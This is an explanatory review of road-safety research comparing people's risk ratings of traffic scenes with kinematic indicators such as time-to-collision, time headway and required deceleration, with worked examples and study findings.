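# Why people's risk ratings of driving scenes differ from time-to-collision and other kinematic indicators

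## What risk ratings and kinematic indicators measure

Road-safety researchers have two quick ways to measure the danger of a traffic scene without waiting for a crash. They can ask people how dangerous it looks or feels, which gives a risk rating, or they can compute a kinematic indicator, which uses only the positions, speeds and accelerations of the road users. The best-known indicator is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. Engineers use indicators to compare junctions and to trigger emergency brakes. Psychologists use ratings to study why drivers slow down where they do. Developers of automated vehicles want both, because a passenger can feel unsafe even when the car is in no danger of hitting anything.

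Risk ratings and kinematic indicators often differ for the same scene. Indicators also differ from one another, and that difference is easier to start with because it involves no human judgement.

### Two cars on a motorway

Car A follows 15 m behind another car, and both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Car B also travels at 30 m/s, but it is 60 m behind a car moving at 20 m/s.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
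| Gap to the leader | 15 m | 60 m |
| Closing speed | 0 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Time-to-collision | infinite | 6 s |
| Time headway | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Required deceleration | 0 m/s² | 0.83 m/s² |

When one car follows another, the formula for TTC is:

TTC = gap ÷ (own speed − leader's speed)

*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses this formula and sets TTC to infinity whenever the gap is not shrinking. Car A is not gaining on its leader, so its TTC is infinite, and would be even at a gap of one metre. Car B's TTC is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 seconds.

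Time headway leaves the leader's speed out:

Time headway = gap ÷ own speed

Car A has a headway of half a second and Car B has a headway of two seconds. According to the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, drivers in steady traffic are normally advised to keep two seconds, so Car B just complies and Car A keeps a quarter of the recommended distance. Car A is therefore riskier by headway, although Car B is riskier by TTC.

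Required deceleration, which engineers abbreviate as DRAC, is the constant braking that would just avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. With a leader at steady speed it is:

Required deceleration = (own speed − leader's speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

Car B must lose 10 m/s of closing speed within 60 m. Under constant braking, the closing speed averages 5 m/s, so the gap closes in 12 seconds and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 m/s². Car A needs no braking, so DRAC ranks the two cars in the same order as TTC. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), a review of such measures, gives the equivalent formula of closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. *PRISMA* (De Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) describes DRAC as the speed difference divided by the closing time. Taking "closing time" to mean TTC gives 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67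 m/s² for Car B, exactly double, so thresholds from different papers need checking before anyone compares them.

De Gelder and colleagues also point out that DRAC means little unless it is compared with how hard the car can brake. Car B's 0.83 m/s² is gentle compared with the braking demand of 4 m/s² at which the emergency phase starts in *Article 2 Definitions*, part of the rules for automatic emergency braking on the UK's legislation site.

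Car A could still hit its leader if the leader brakes at, say, 6 m/s². One second later the gap is 12 m, the leader has slowed to 24 m/s, and Car A's TTC has dropped from infinity to 2 seconds. If Car A's driver starts braking at that moment, the car needs 7.5 m/s² to avoid a collision: 6 to match the leader's braking and 1.5 to remove the speed difference. *Aspects of Road Layout that Affect Drivers' Perception and Risk Taking* (Watts and Quimby, 1980) cites the British Highway Code's figure of 0.67 g, or about 6.6 m/s², for emergency braking on a straight, dry, level road, which would be too little to keep Car A from hitting its leader.

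Headway captures this danger. When two cars at the same speed brake equally hard, the follower stays clear only if its driver reacts within the headway, which is half a second for Car A. Watts and Quimby had measured reaction times of about 1.85 seconds to simulated hazards. But headway understates the danger to Car B. If Car B's leader brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 33 m, while Car B needs 75 m once its brakes are on. With the 60 m gap, Car B's driver has 18 m in which to react, or 0.6 seconds. The two cars are therefore in nearly the same danger if their leaders brake hard, even though TTC and headway rank them in opposite orders.

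### What time-to-collision assumes

*Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed time to collision (TTC) as a measure for distinguishing near misses from ordinary traffic. Vehicle rules now use it too, including *AIS-185* (2026), an Indian standard that defines TTC as longitudinal distance divided by longitudinal relative speed "at any instant in time".

Time-to-collision assumes constant velocity. Real road users speed up, steer and respond to each other, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that extrapolating from constant velocity may become unreliable when they do. Car B's driver will almost certainly brake or change lanes, so six seconds is the time available to act and a poor forecast of what will happen.

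TTC also requires a collision course, meaning that two road users will collide if neither changes speed or direction. Westhofen and colleagues define TTC generally as the time until the predicted distance between two road users first falls to zero, or infinity if it never does. A car following another in the same lane is on a collision course whenever it is the faster of the two. At a junction, road users whose paths cross are on a collision course only if they are predicted to reach the crossing point at the same instant, which is rare. Including each vehicle's real length and width in the calculation helps somewhat, but Westhofen and colleagues still advise against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections.

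When paths cross, analysts often use post-encroachment time instead of TTC. This is the time between one road user leaving a shared spot and the other reaching it. If a cyclist clears the spot 0.8 seconds before a car arrives, both at constant speed, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, while the TTC is infinite throughout. Analysts can compute post-encroachment time only after the encounter and only for a known shared area, and it is the same whether the car braked hard to create the 0.8-second gap or nobody reacted.

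TTC covers one pair of road users at a time. A lorry 10 m behind Car B would make hard braking a much worse option but leave the TTC at 6 seconds. An analyst can take the smallest TTC among all the pairs in a scene, but that ignores the other pairs. *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway* describes the limitation more broadly, saying that such indicators cover a preset range of possible pre-crash situations for a pair of vehicles. They don't cover a car drifting towards a ditch on an empty road, because there is no second road user.

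TTC also does not account for how severe the injuries from a collision would be. A car moving at half a metre per second towards another car parked 3 m away has a TTC of 6 seconds, the same as Car B. In *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018) contrast parking-lot bumps, which hardly matter for road safety, with a near miss between a cyclist and a fast, heavy truck. Their manual is for observers who count traffic conflicts, which are encounters that would end in a collision unless someone brakes, steers or accelerates. The observers grade each conflict by the time left to the collision when the first road user starts to evade, and by that road user's speed at that moment. Including speed partly accounts for the likely injury. Laureshyn and Várhelyi would rather grade events by how close they came to a serious personal injury, but they concede that it is not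 obvious how to estimate the injury risk of a collision that people avoided. Observers would not count Car A, however closely it follows, because it is not on a collision course.

### How researchers collect ratings

A rating starts with a question, and researchers have asked rather different ones.

The simplest rating task asks people to score a short film after watching it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people simulated motorway events from the viewpoint of someone riding in an automated car. They cut each event into six-second clips, and after each clip participants rated its most dangerous moment on a slider from 0 to 10. The most natural TTC value to compare with such a rating is therefore the lowest in the six seconds, not the average.

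Other researchers record ratings continuously. In 1974 Pelz and Krupat had 60 students watch five minutes of highway driving while moving a lever between "safe" and "unsafe". In *What's the Risk?* (2014), Charlton, Starkey and colleagues replaced the lever with a thumbwheel on a simulator's steering wheel, which 69 drivers turned while watching films of New Zealand rural roads. The scale ran from safe (completely at ease, as when parked) to unsafe (extremely threatened or in immediate danger of a serious accident). *The identification of factors affecting drivers' perceived risk in pedestrian-vehicle interaction* used a cruder method, in which 1,082 participants held down a key for as long as they felt a situation could become risky, then gave a slider score when the video ended.

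Still photographs don't show speed, so nobody, including the rater, can calculate a TTC from them. De Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, collected ratings from 1,378 people, each of whom saw 100 out of 210 dashcam images and answered as a driver "how risky would you judge this situation", from 0 to 10. They avoided film because its ratings can be ambiguous. If the filmed driver approaches a busy crossing and brakes, a viewer may give a low rating because the driver slowed down or a high one because the crossing is busy, and the researcher cannot tell which the viewer had in mind.

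Paired comparison drops the scale. In *Scoring Cycling Environments Perceived Safety using Pairwise Image Comparisons* (2023), respondents saw two street images at a time, drawn from 4,481 taken in Berlin, and picked the one that looked safer for cycling. Statistical models can turn many such choices into scores. Li and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, though they take their pairs from driving records and physical reasoning and not from people's choices. The model gives every scene a score, and the probability that scene 1 comes out as the riskier of two is:

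P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of scene 1 − score of scene 2

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of one point gives about 73 per cent. Because the probability depends only on the difference between scores, the scores rank scenes without showing whether any of them is dangerous. Li and colleagues argue that ranking two situations is often easier than giving one of them a calibrated collision probability.

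Finally, people can rate a road while they drive on it. Watts and Quimby had 60 drivers drive a 16-mile route twice, the first time for practice, and cued them at 45 places to call out a number from 0 (no chance of a near miss) to 10 (a good chance of one). A near miss meant severe braking or swerving by the driver, or by someone else trying to avoid the driver's car.

These tasks do not all measure the same thing. Watts and Quimby asked for something close to a probability, Charlton and colleagues asked for a feeling that depends partly on the seriousness of the accident, and the Berlin survey measured preferences between streets. Ratings also vary with the rater's role. In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) got their highest ratings from observers and their lowest from drivers. None of the tasks required raters to estimate how many seconds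 remained before a collision.

### Four quantities under one name

Writers on traffic use "risk" for at least four quantities, including perceived risk and kinematic closeness to collision. Perceived risk is how dangerous a person feels or judges a situation to be, and a risk rating is the person's report of it. Time-to-collision (TTC) and related indicators measure kinematic closeness to collision for particular road users at a particular instant.

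A road-design score estimates the danger of a stretch of road from its features, using experts' judgement or a formula that experts wrote. KiwiRAP, New Zealand's road assessment programme, rates 13 features for every 100 m of state highway, including lane width, shoulder width, bends and the severity of roadside hazards. The score is the same for every car on that stretch. Crash risk is the probability of a crash, estimated from crash records and sometimes weighted by injury.

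The term "objective risk" is especially confusing because researchers use it for different measures. Charlton and colleagues use it for the KiwiRAP score, as do Turner, Khoo and England (2014) in *How drivers judge the safety of the road*. Watts and Quimby use it for daylight injury accidents per hundred million vehicles passing a site. Two papers can therefore both report that drivers misjudge objective risk even though they compare drivers' judgments with different measures.

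The chance of a crash best fits the word "risk", but nobody can measure it from a single scene. De Gelder and colleagues cite about 1.3 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres in the United States in 2018. A car at 30 m/s covers 180 m in a six-second clip, so its average chance of crashing during the clip is around one in four million. Some clips must be far more dangerous than others, but almost all end without a crash. Li and colleagues therefore call collision risk latent, and de Gelder and colleagues say it has no known ground truth. Laureshyn and Várhelyi note that even at a fixed site, the number of recorded accidents is an indirect measure, because it varies by chance from year to year around an expected number that researchers can only estimate.

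For these reasons, a disagreement between two of the four does not show which is wrong. A passenger who rates Car A's risk at eight out of ten while its TTC is infinite has not necessarily misjudged anything. The passenger may be thinking of what would happen if the leader braked, a possibility the TTC formula excludes. Ratings also cannot be converted into seconds, so researchers can compare how the two measures rank a set of scenes, or how they rise and fall together, but cannot determine whether a given rating is too high for a given TTC.

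Crash records do not always show how dangerous a place is either. Of Watts and Quimby's 45 sites, the one drivers most over-rated compared with its accident record was a hump-back bridge on a rural road. They ranked it third for danger, although it had no reported injury accident in four years. But only about 97 vehicles an hour crossed it, and at that flow a single accident would have put it among the worst five or so sites. Watts and Quimby also measured how far ahead drivers could see there, and found that nearly half crossed too fast to stop for an obstacle just beyond the crest. Drivers' sense of danger may have helped prevent crashes on the bridge, as Charlton and colleagues report that Watts and Quimby suggested of such places. TTC does not capture this danger either, because it is infinite for a car on the bridge with no other road user in view.

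## How closely ratings follow kinematic indicators in experiments

The most direct way to test whether people's ratings agree with a kinematic indicator is to film encounters, ask people how dangerous each one was, and compute the indicator from the same film. Researchers usually report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if the ratings and the indicator have no linear relation and 1 or −1 if the relation is perfectly linear. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation they have in common, so a correlation of 0.5 means they share only a quarter of their variation. The correlation with TTC is normally negative, because a shorter time goes with a higher rating.

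### The first comparisons on film

TTC changes from moment to moment, so Hayward used the minimum TTC in each encounter and suggested counting any minimum below 1.0 second as a serious conflict. Van der Horst describes this method in a paper in Kraay's *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Traffic Conflicts Techniques* (1982). While two vehicles stay on a collision course at steady speed, TTC falls linearly. When one of them brakes or swerves, TTC reaches a minimum and then rises back to infinity.

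According to Jafari and Liu (2024), in *Perceived Time To Collision as Public Space Users’ Discomfort Metric*, Hayward showed recordings of dangerous events to observers who were trained but "unaware", presumably of the measure under test. Minimum time-to-collision (TTC) predicted most of the danger levels they reported. This is encouraging for TTC, but "most" leaves unclear how often it failed or by how much.

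Shinar's *The traffic conflict technique* (1984) compared people's severity ratings of filmed traffic conflicts with an objective measure of severity. Two groups of people took part, and each person rated the same conflicts three times. Rater reliability, which is the agreement between people or between one person's repeated ratings, ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. The ratings' correlations with the objective measure ranged from 0.43 to 0.66, so the measure accounted for 18 to 44 per cent of the variation in ratings. Because people agreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings much more closely than with the measure, they must have been responding consistently to something it left out or weighted differently.

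### Eight teams at three Swedish junctions

In 1983 eight teams of conflict observers, from Austria, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, watched the same three junctions in Malmö for nine days, each using its own method. *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) reports that the teams together recorded 973 conflicts. The Swedish team noted 93 and the British team 387, so the teams differed in what they thought worth recording. A Dutch institute then measured 117 of the conflicts from video, four times a second, to get minimum TTC, speeds, braking and distances. Nearly all of these had been recorded by at least four teams.

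The teams graded severity on different scales, so Grayson and colleagues used a form of principal components analysis to find the one scale that best summarised all eight sets of scores. Every team's scores correlated with this common scale at between 0.50 and 0.72, and minimum TTC correlated with it at −0.46.

That figure slightly understates how closely ratings follow TTC, because it gives a half-second difference the same weight at every TTC. Half a second matters a great deal when one second is left but hardly at all when four are left. When Grayson and colleagues allowed the TTC scale to be nonlinear, it became roughly logarithmic and the size of the correlation rose to 0.60. The smallest distance between the road users, which includes no information about speed, reached 0.55 by itself. Adding distance to TTC raised the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.63, but adding the types of road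 user involved raised it to 0.67. TTC doesn't account for who would be hurt, whereas observers tended to grade conflicts with pedestrians as the most severe and conflicts among cars and lorries as the least severe.

With ten variables in the analysis, the correlation reached 0.83. Some of that must be due to chance, because the method could rescale each variable freely and had only 116 conflicts to fit. Post-encroachment time contributed almost nothing (−0.04), and it was missing for 43 of the 117 conflicts, mostly because one of the road users had stopped.

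Conflicts that observers graded as severe always had a low TTC, but observers also graded many low-TTC conflicts as mild. Grayson and colleagues state the reverse in their summary, but their plot of the data supports this version, as does Kraay's (1985) detailed analysis in *An International Study on the Calibration of Traffic Conflict Techniques*. The Swedish method treats a conflict with a TTC below 1.5 seconds as serious. Only 9 per cent of the conflicts the Swedish team scored had a minimum TTC above that threshold, but the team left about half of the conflicts below it unscored.

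Kraay suggests that how serious a conflict looks may depend on who goes first. A cyclist riding towards the side of a car and a car driving nose-first towards a cyclist can have the same TTC, but observers may see the second as much worse. Fourteen conflicts had no TTC because the road users were never on a collision course, though Kraay says such near misses can feel clearly serious.

### How much of the gap is noise

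Two statistical effects would lower these correlations even if people judged danger exactly as the indicator does. One is disagreement among the raters. If two people can't agree on a scene, no indicator can match them both. The standard formula for the limit is:

Highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the indicator)

If the indicator has no measurement error, ratings with a reliability of 0.82, Shinar's lowest, could still correlate with it at up to 0.91. Noise in the ratings therefore explains little of the shortfall.

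At Malmö the teams agreed much less. Correlations between pairs of teams ranged from 0.12 to 0.52 on the 117 conflicts, and averaged 0.29 across the 28 pairs. If that average is a fair estimate of one team's reliability, no indicator could have correlated with a typical team at much more than 0.54. The best combination of TTC and post-encroachment time did not exceed 0.41 for any team, which is less weak given that limit. Much of the disagreement was about which events to record. Grayson and colleagues found that once the teams had recorded a conflict, they agreed fairly well on how severe it was.

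The common severity scale is more reliable than any one team's scores, because individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

Reliability of 8 teams together = (8 × 0.29) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.29) = 0.77

The limit is then √0.77, or 0.88, and the straight-line correlation of 0.46 is about half of it.

| Comparison | Correlation (size) | Variation shared | Limit set by rater agreement |
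|---|---|---|---|
| *The traffic conflict technique*, objective measure | 0.43 to 0.66 | 18 to 44% | 0.91 or more |
| Grayson and colleagues, minimum TTC | 0.46 | 21% | about 0.88 |
| The same, TTC rescaled | 0.60 | 36% | about 0.88 |
| The same, with type of road user | 0.67 | 45% | about 0.88 |

The other effect comes from the choice of events. A correlation shrinks when a sample covers only a narrow range, much as height predicts little about skill within a team of very tall basketball players. The Malmö sample had lost most of its uneventful encounters before anyone measured them, and Kraay reports that only 37 per cent of the conflicts had a TTC above 1.5 seconds. Statisticians can estimate what a wider sample would have given:

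Corrected correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the observed correlation and u is the spread of the indicator in the wider population divided by its spread in the sample. If TTC varied twice as much in ordinary traffic as in the Malmö sample, the correlation of 0.46 would become 0.72. The factor of two is only an illustration, and 0.72 is probably too high because the formula assumes a straight-line relation, which the Malmö data contradict. Conversely, adding many obviously safe scenes to a sample will produce a high correlation even if the indicator is useless for telling one risky scene from another.

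### Braking and swerving as a clue

Observers can also see how violently people react, and some conflict methods require them to take this into account. Baguley describes the British scheme in the 1982 proceedings. It combines the time left when the evasive action begins, how hard the driver brakes or swerves, whether the driver does both, and how far apart the vehicles end up. If the vehicles end up within one car length without touching, light braking that began early gives grade 2 and emergency braking that began late gives grade 4.

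People largely agree on how sudden a reaction is. In a study Güttinger describes in the same volume, untrained observers judged evasive actions on videotape. Their judgements correlated at 0.75 for the reactions of drivers and riders and 0.87 for those of pedestrians. A selected and trained team of eight, judging 54 reactions, reached 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

Measured braking at Malmö nevertheless correlated only weakly with severity. Across all the conflicts, the correlations between the two road users' decelerations and the common scale had magnitudes of only 0.12 and 0.20. In the 26 right-angle conflicts between cars, the correlation for the car on the minor road had a magnitude of 0.43. Grayson and colleagues conclude that braking matters in some situations, but that pooling different situations hides its effect. That's plausible, but with only 26 conflicts, the 95 per cent confidence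 interval for the 0.43 figure runs from about 0.05 to 0.70.

A more serious problem with using evasive action as a sign of danger is that people sometimes collide without taking any. Cameras recorded three slight collisions during the Malmö fieldwork, and Kraay reports that nobody took evasive action in any of them. An observer who graded danger by how violently people reacted would have seen no sign of it before contact.

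### Cyclists and turning vehicles

Much of the trouble at Malmö came from mixing lorries, pedestrians and bicycles in one sample. In *What constitutes traffic event severity in terms of human danger perception?*, Yastremska-Kravchenko, Laureshyn and colleagues (2022) avoided this by studying only encounters in which a cyclist rides straight through an intersection while a motor vehicle turns left or right across their path. They compared people's judgements of video recordings with objective indicators using binary logistic regression, which predicts a judgement that has two possible outcomes. The method uses the same S-shaped formula as the Bradley–Terry model, but replaces the difference between scores with a weighted sum of indicators. The weights show which indicators help to predict the judgement.

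Indicators of closeness and indicators of the likely consequences both mattered, and neither would be enough alone. TTC ignores how hard the road users would hit each other, and an indicator of consequences alone would overstate the threat from a fast car that will reach the crossing point long after the cyclist has left. Yastremska-Kravchenko and colleagues argue that many indicators produce counter-intuitive rankings because they neglect one component or the other. A few measures, such as Extended Delta-V, are meant to combine the two. *Microscopic behaviour analysis using video recordings* (Yastremska-Kravchenko, 2025) concludes that engineers should estimate the energy of a possible impact as well as how close the road users came.

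The start of the evasive action was the most informative moment. Minimum TTC usually comes later, after someone has already responded, so it reflects both the danger the road users faced and how well they dealt with it. A driver who brakes hard and early can keep the minimum TTC high in a situation that viewers may still remember as alarming. Kraay suspected something similar in 1985 and proposed looking at TTC at the start of evasive action to understand how observers estimate it.

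### The same question at Indian junctions

In *Evaluating the Relationship between Surrogate Safety Measures and Traffic Event Severity*, Diwakar and colleagues (2023) had five trained observers classify 1,141 encounters between pairs of vehicles as low, medium or high risk. The encounters took place at six uncontrolled intersections in Nagpur and Visakhapatnam, where motorised two-wheelers, cars and auto rickshaws made up about 95 per cent of the traffic.

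In many of the encounters, the vehicles were not on a collision course, so Diwakar and colleagues replaced TTC with T2, the time until the later of the two vehicles reaches the spot where their paths cross. T2 equals TTC when the vehicles are on a collision course and remains finite when they are not. The researchers also measured distances, speeds, deceleration and post-encroachment time.

No single indicator adequately explained the observers' ratings. In the model for all 1,141 encounters, distance contributed most, followed by the presence of evasive action. For the 905 encounters with evasive action, adding measurements from the moment it began improved the model, and those measurements became the most important predictors. Diwakar and colleagues compare this result with work from 1991 in which observers could judge a conflict's danger from its first few seconds.

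Part of the agreement with the cyclist study may come from the instructions. Diwakar and colleagues told their observers beforehand that the likelihood of a collision depends on how close the vehicles come and on what they do to avoid each other, so observers who gave weight to closeness and evasive action were following those instructions. Raters can also pick up an indicator from their materials. The Swedish observers in *The Malmö Study* estimated TTC as part of their method, and under the protocol in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, trained staff see basic kinematic charts alongside the video. Both practices can make ratings more consistent, but they also make the ratings a poor independent test of the indicator.

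The best Indian model put 98.1 per cent of encounters in the right category, but that figure is hard to trust. The five observers' consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.82, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.48 between any two of them. That is a fair amount of disagreement for ratings that a model predicted so well. Diwakar and colleagues also describe no separate test set, and a high percentage is easy to achieve when most encounters fall into one category.

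Diwakar and colleagues also suggest that analysts could save time by studying only encounters with evasive action. The Malmö collisions are a good reason not to, and so is one of their own examples. In it, a pair of two-wheelers cross at right angles at speed and neither reacts, yet they class the encounter as risky.

### One threshold for motorway and city

An indicator can rank the encounters on one road well and still do badly when an analyst pools several roads. This happens if the same TTC feels different in different places. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, in *Varying critical time to collision*, looked for such differences in drone recordings of 9,956 vehicles on an American expressway and 10,510 at an American urban intersection. They didn't ask anyone for a rating. They assumed that drivers feel uncomfortable at distances that other vehicles seldom occupy, and estimated where discomfort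 sets in at each closing speed. They then fitted a straight line:

Spacing = fixed distance + closing speed × critical time

The critical time from clear discomfort to collision was 3.98 seconds on the expressway. At the intersection, it was 2.40 seconds for vehicles travelling along the same line and 2.84 seconds for vehicles turning, changing lanes or otherwise meeting at an angle. Leaving aside the fixed distance, a TTC of 3 seconds would therefore be uncomfortable on the expressway but acceptable at the intersection.

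The fixed distance is a further problem for any single TTC threshold because it makes the TTC at which discomfort begins depend on closing speed. Dividing the equation by closing speed shows that this TTC equals the critical time plus the fixed distance divided by closing speed. A fixed distance of 5 m, for example, would add 0.5 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s but 2.5 s at 2 m/s. Slow approaches would therefore feel too close at TTC values that look safe.

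Jiao and colleagues interpret the results as showing that drivers perceive danger sooner on highways. A simpler explanation is that junctions force vehicles close together whether or not drivers like it. Spacing reflects what drivers tolerate as well as what they prefer, so the exact thresholds need checking against ratings. The general warning still fits the Malmö results, and Grayson and colleagues had already advised interpreting TTC separately for each type of conflict.

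### Where ratings and indicators agree

Ratings follow kinematic indicators most closely in simple, low-speed encounters. Jafari and Liu had ten pairs of people, one on an e-scooter and one on foot, pass each other in a marked strip three metres wide. Each pair made ten passes face to face and ten with the scooter overtaking from behind. After every pass, both people rated their greatest discomfort on a seven-step scale from "comfortable" to "collision", which gave 400 reports. The reports correlated strongly with the lowest "perceived TTC" when the person could see the other coming.

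Perceived TTC is the distance between two people divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. It stays finite before they pass, even if their paths would never meet. When two people pass on straight, parallel paths at steady speed, its minimum works out as:

Minimum perceived TTC = 2 × sideways gap ÷ relative speed

A gap of 1.3 m and a relative speed of 5 m/s give 0.52 seconds, the typical value in the face-to-face trials. The result roughly means that people dislike others passing close and fast, which ordinary time-to-collision would not capture. Jafari and Liu also cite a hallway experiment by Hasegawa and colleagues with a pedestrian and a Segway-type vehicle. In that experiment, a model that treats people as repelling one another accounted for about 68 per cent of the variation in reported danger, equivalent to a correlation of 0.82.

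These experiments favored a close match between ratings and indicators because the same two kinds of road user met in the same corridor every time. Repeated reports from one person are also not independent evidence. Similar encounters alone don't guarantee a close match, though. When Grayson and colleagues narrowed the Malmö sample to 54 conflicts between cars, the rescaled TTC correlated with severity at −0.53, almost the same as the −0.51 for the whole sample.

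In mixed street traffic, a single indicator shares between a fifth and a little under half of its variation with people's ratings, and rater disagreement accounts for only a modest part of the rest. These experiments had far fewer raters than the 2,164 in He and colleagues' motorway study, but more raters would mainly make the ratings steadier. Ratings and indicators agree best for severe encounters, where a high rating nearly always comes with a short TTC. They agree least for encounters with a short TTC that observers find unremarkable and for near misses that never involved a collision course. An analyst who sorts video by TTC alone will therefore collect many unremarkable encounters and leave out those near misses.

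## What people read from vehicle motion that time-to-collision leaves out

Time-to-collision (TTC) reduces an encounter to a single number, but people can also see how close the vehicles are, how fast they are going, how much room there is to escape and how heavy the other vehicle is. They use this information when they judge danger, so their ratings would differ from TTC even on a featureless road where nobody signalled.

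### Close but not closing

*Development of Individually Tailored Risk Feeling Formula Based on Drivers' Perception-Action System* (Kondoh, 2019) measured how feelings of risk depend on time headway when TTC is infinite. People in a driving simulator followed a car at a matching speed for ten seconds, saw a blank screen for two seconds, and then followed the car again at a different headway. They reported how many times riskier the second drive felt. In one version, ten people drove at 100 km/h and the gap varied. In the other, the gap stayed at 20 m and the speed varied from 5.7 to 40 m/s. Headways ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds in both versions.

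Reported risk was almost exactly proportional to the inverse of headway, so halving the headway roughly doubled the feeling of risk, whether the gap was shorter or the speed was higher. Kondoh fitted power functions and got exponents of 0.93 when the gap varied and 1.05 when the speed varied, where 1 means exact proportion. Over the whole range, the fitted risk rises six- to eightfold while TTC stays infinite.

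Kondoh then had nine people compare how strongly a car ahead seemed to be approaching. Their answers were roughly proportional to the inverse of TTC, with an exponent of 0.98 when the closing speed was constant and 1.13 when the leader braked steadily. (These people judged approach and not risk, although Kondoh treats the result as part of the feeling of risk.) Taking the inverse also removes a practical difficulty, because an infinite TTC becomes a zero. The two results can then go into one sum:

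Risk feeling = a ÷ headway + b ÷ TTC

Kondoh calls the headway part latent risk, since nothing will happen unless the leader does something unexpected. The TTC part is manifest risk, since the cars will touch if both carry on as they are. To find the weights, ten men compared combinations of headway and TTC at 100 km/h, on a scale that gave a one-second headway with no closing speed a value of 1. Kondoh's fit gave a = 1 and b = 5. Both headway and TTC have the gap on top, so the formula simplifies to:

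Risk feeling = (own speed + 5 × closing speed) ÷ gap

For Car A, 15 m behind a leader at the same speed, the formula gives 30 ÷ 15 = 2.0. For Car B, 60 m behind a leader that is 10 m/s slower, it gives (30 + 50) ÷ 60 = 1.33. The formula predicts that Car A feels 50% riskier than Car B, which reverses the TTC ranking. Car A scores higher for any b below 9.

The weight of 5 is probably too high. At a headway of half a second, the average ratings stayed between 1.84 and 1.96 whatever the closing speed, while at two seconds they rose from 0.59 to 1.34. A simple sum can't reproduce this, because it adds the same amount for closing speed at every headway. If the highest inverse TTC was 0.3 per second, as Kondoh's plot indicates, the formula adds 1.5, which is twice the rise at two seconds. A weight of about 2 would fit these averages better, and would lower Car B's score to 0.83 while leaving Car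 A's unchanged.

Kondoh also compared the formula with real braking. Fifteen drivers covered a 35-minute loop of freeways around Minneapolis and St Paul, and braked 329 times after following another car for at least four seconds. Kondoh took the most extreme 1 per cent of braking events at each headway and drew a line through them:

1 ÷ headway + 4 ÷ TTC = 2

Car A lies exactly on this line. The weights are close to those from the simulator, but the 329 events are spread over about a dozen headway bands. A typical band has fewer than 30 events, so its most extreme 1 per cent is a single event. These drivers also did not rate anything. Kondoh assumes that the line marks the point where braking becomes uncomfortable.

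Drivers also differ in how much latent risk they accept. On a Japanese expressway, ten men followed other cars at median headways ranging from 1.4 to 3.0 seconds. Kondoh therefore proposes dividing each term in the formula by the value at which the individual driver usually brakes. The tailored formula distinguished braking from only lifting off the accelerator better than a formula with the same weights for every driver, both in a simulator and in everyday driving.

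### Speed and headway thresholds

Ratings of risk rise with speed even when there is no other vehicle to hit. In a 2008 study described in Lewis-Evans's *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (2012), Fuller, McHugh and Pender showed people films of a residential street, a dual carriageway and a rural road, digitally altered to change the apparent speed. The films included no other moving vehicles, so a car-to-car TTC would have been infinite throughout. After each clip, participants rated how difficult the drive would be and how much risk they would feel, and estimated how often they would lose control or crash.

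Fuller and colleagues found that difficulty and feelings of risk both rose almost linearly with speed, with an r² of 0.98. They had expected feelings of risk to stay low until some critical speed, but only the estimates of losing control showed such a threshold.

Lewis-Evans suspected that the order of the clips had helped produce the straight line. The clips of each road began at the slowest speed and got faster by 5 mph each time, which might encourage people to add a little to their last answer. (Fuller told Lewis-Evans that other orders had given similar results.) Lewis-Evans therefore presented speeds in random order to 47 students in a driving simulator, with the speedometer covered and no other traffic. The speeds were 10 km/h apart, from 20 to 100 km/h on a residential road and from 80 to 160 km/h on a dual carriageway.

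When participants steered the car themselves, their ratings of how risky it felt were unrelated to speed across the three slowest speeds on either road. The ratings began to rise at around 50 km/h on the residential road and 110 km/h on the dual carriageway. Above those points, speed accounted for 51 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, respectively. When participants chose their own speed, they averaged 58 km/h on the residential road and 117 km/h on the dual carriageway, and for the most part their ratings rose clearly only above the speed they had chosen.

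Lewis-Evans interprets this as evidence against the idea that drivers continuously monitor a feeling of risk and hold it at a preferred level. In Lewis-Evans's view, drivers normally feel little or no risk, and the feeling warns them when they go too fast. That may be right, but the flat part is based on only three speeds per road. Average ratings in the flat part were also between 1 and 2 on a scale that started at 1, for "no risk", so the scale could not capture small differences in a faint feeling. Fuller's 0.98 is also hard to compare with Lewis-Evans's lower figures, because it almost certainly describes averages, which scatter much less than individual ratings.

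Ratings follow a similar pattern for headway. In *That's close enough* (2010), Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis found that ratings of risk, difficulty and effort were low or nil at long headways and began to rise noticeably once headway fell to around two seconds. Driving experience made no difference. In a dissertation with three simulator experiments, Siebert tested headways from 0.5 to 4 seconds at 50, 100 and 150 km/h and also found signs of a threshold. Siebert, Oehl and Pfister consider it unsettled whether ratings rise linearly as headway shortens or only below a threshold.

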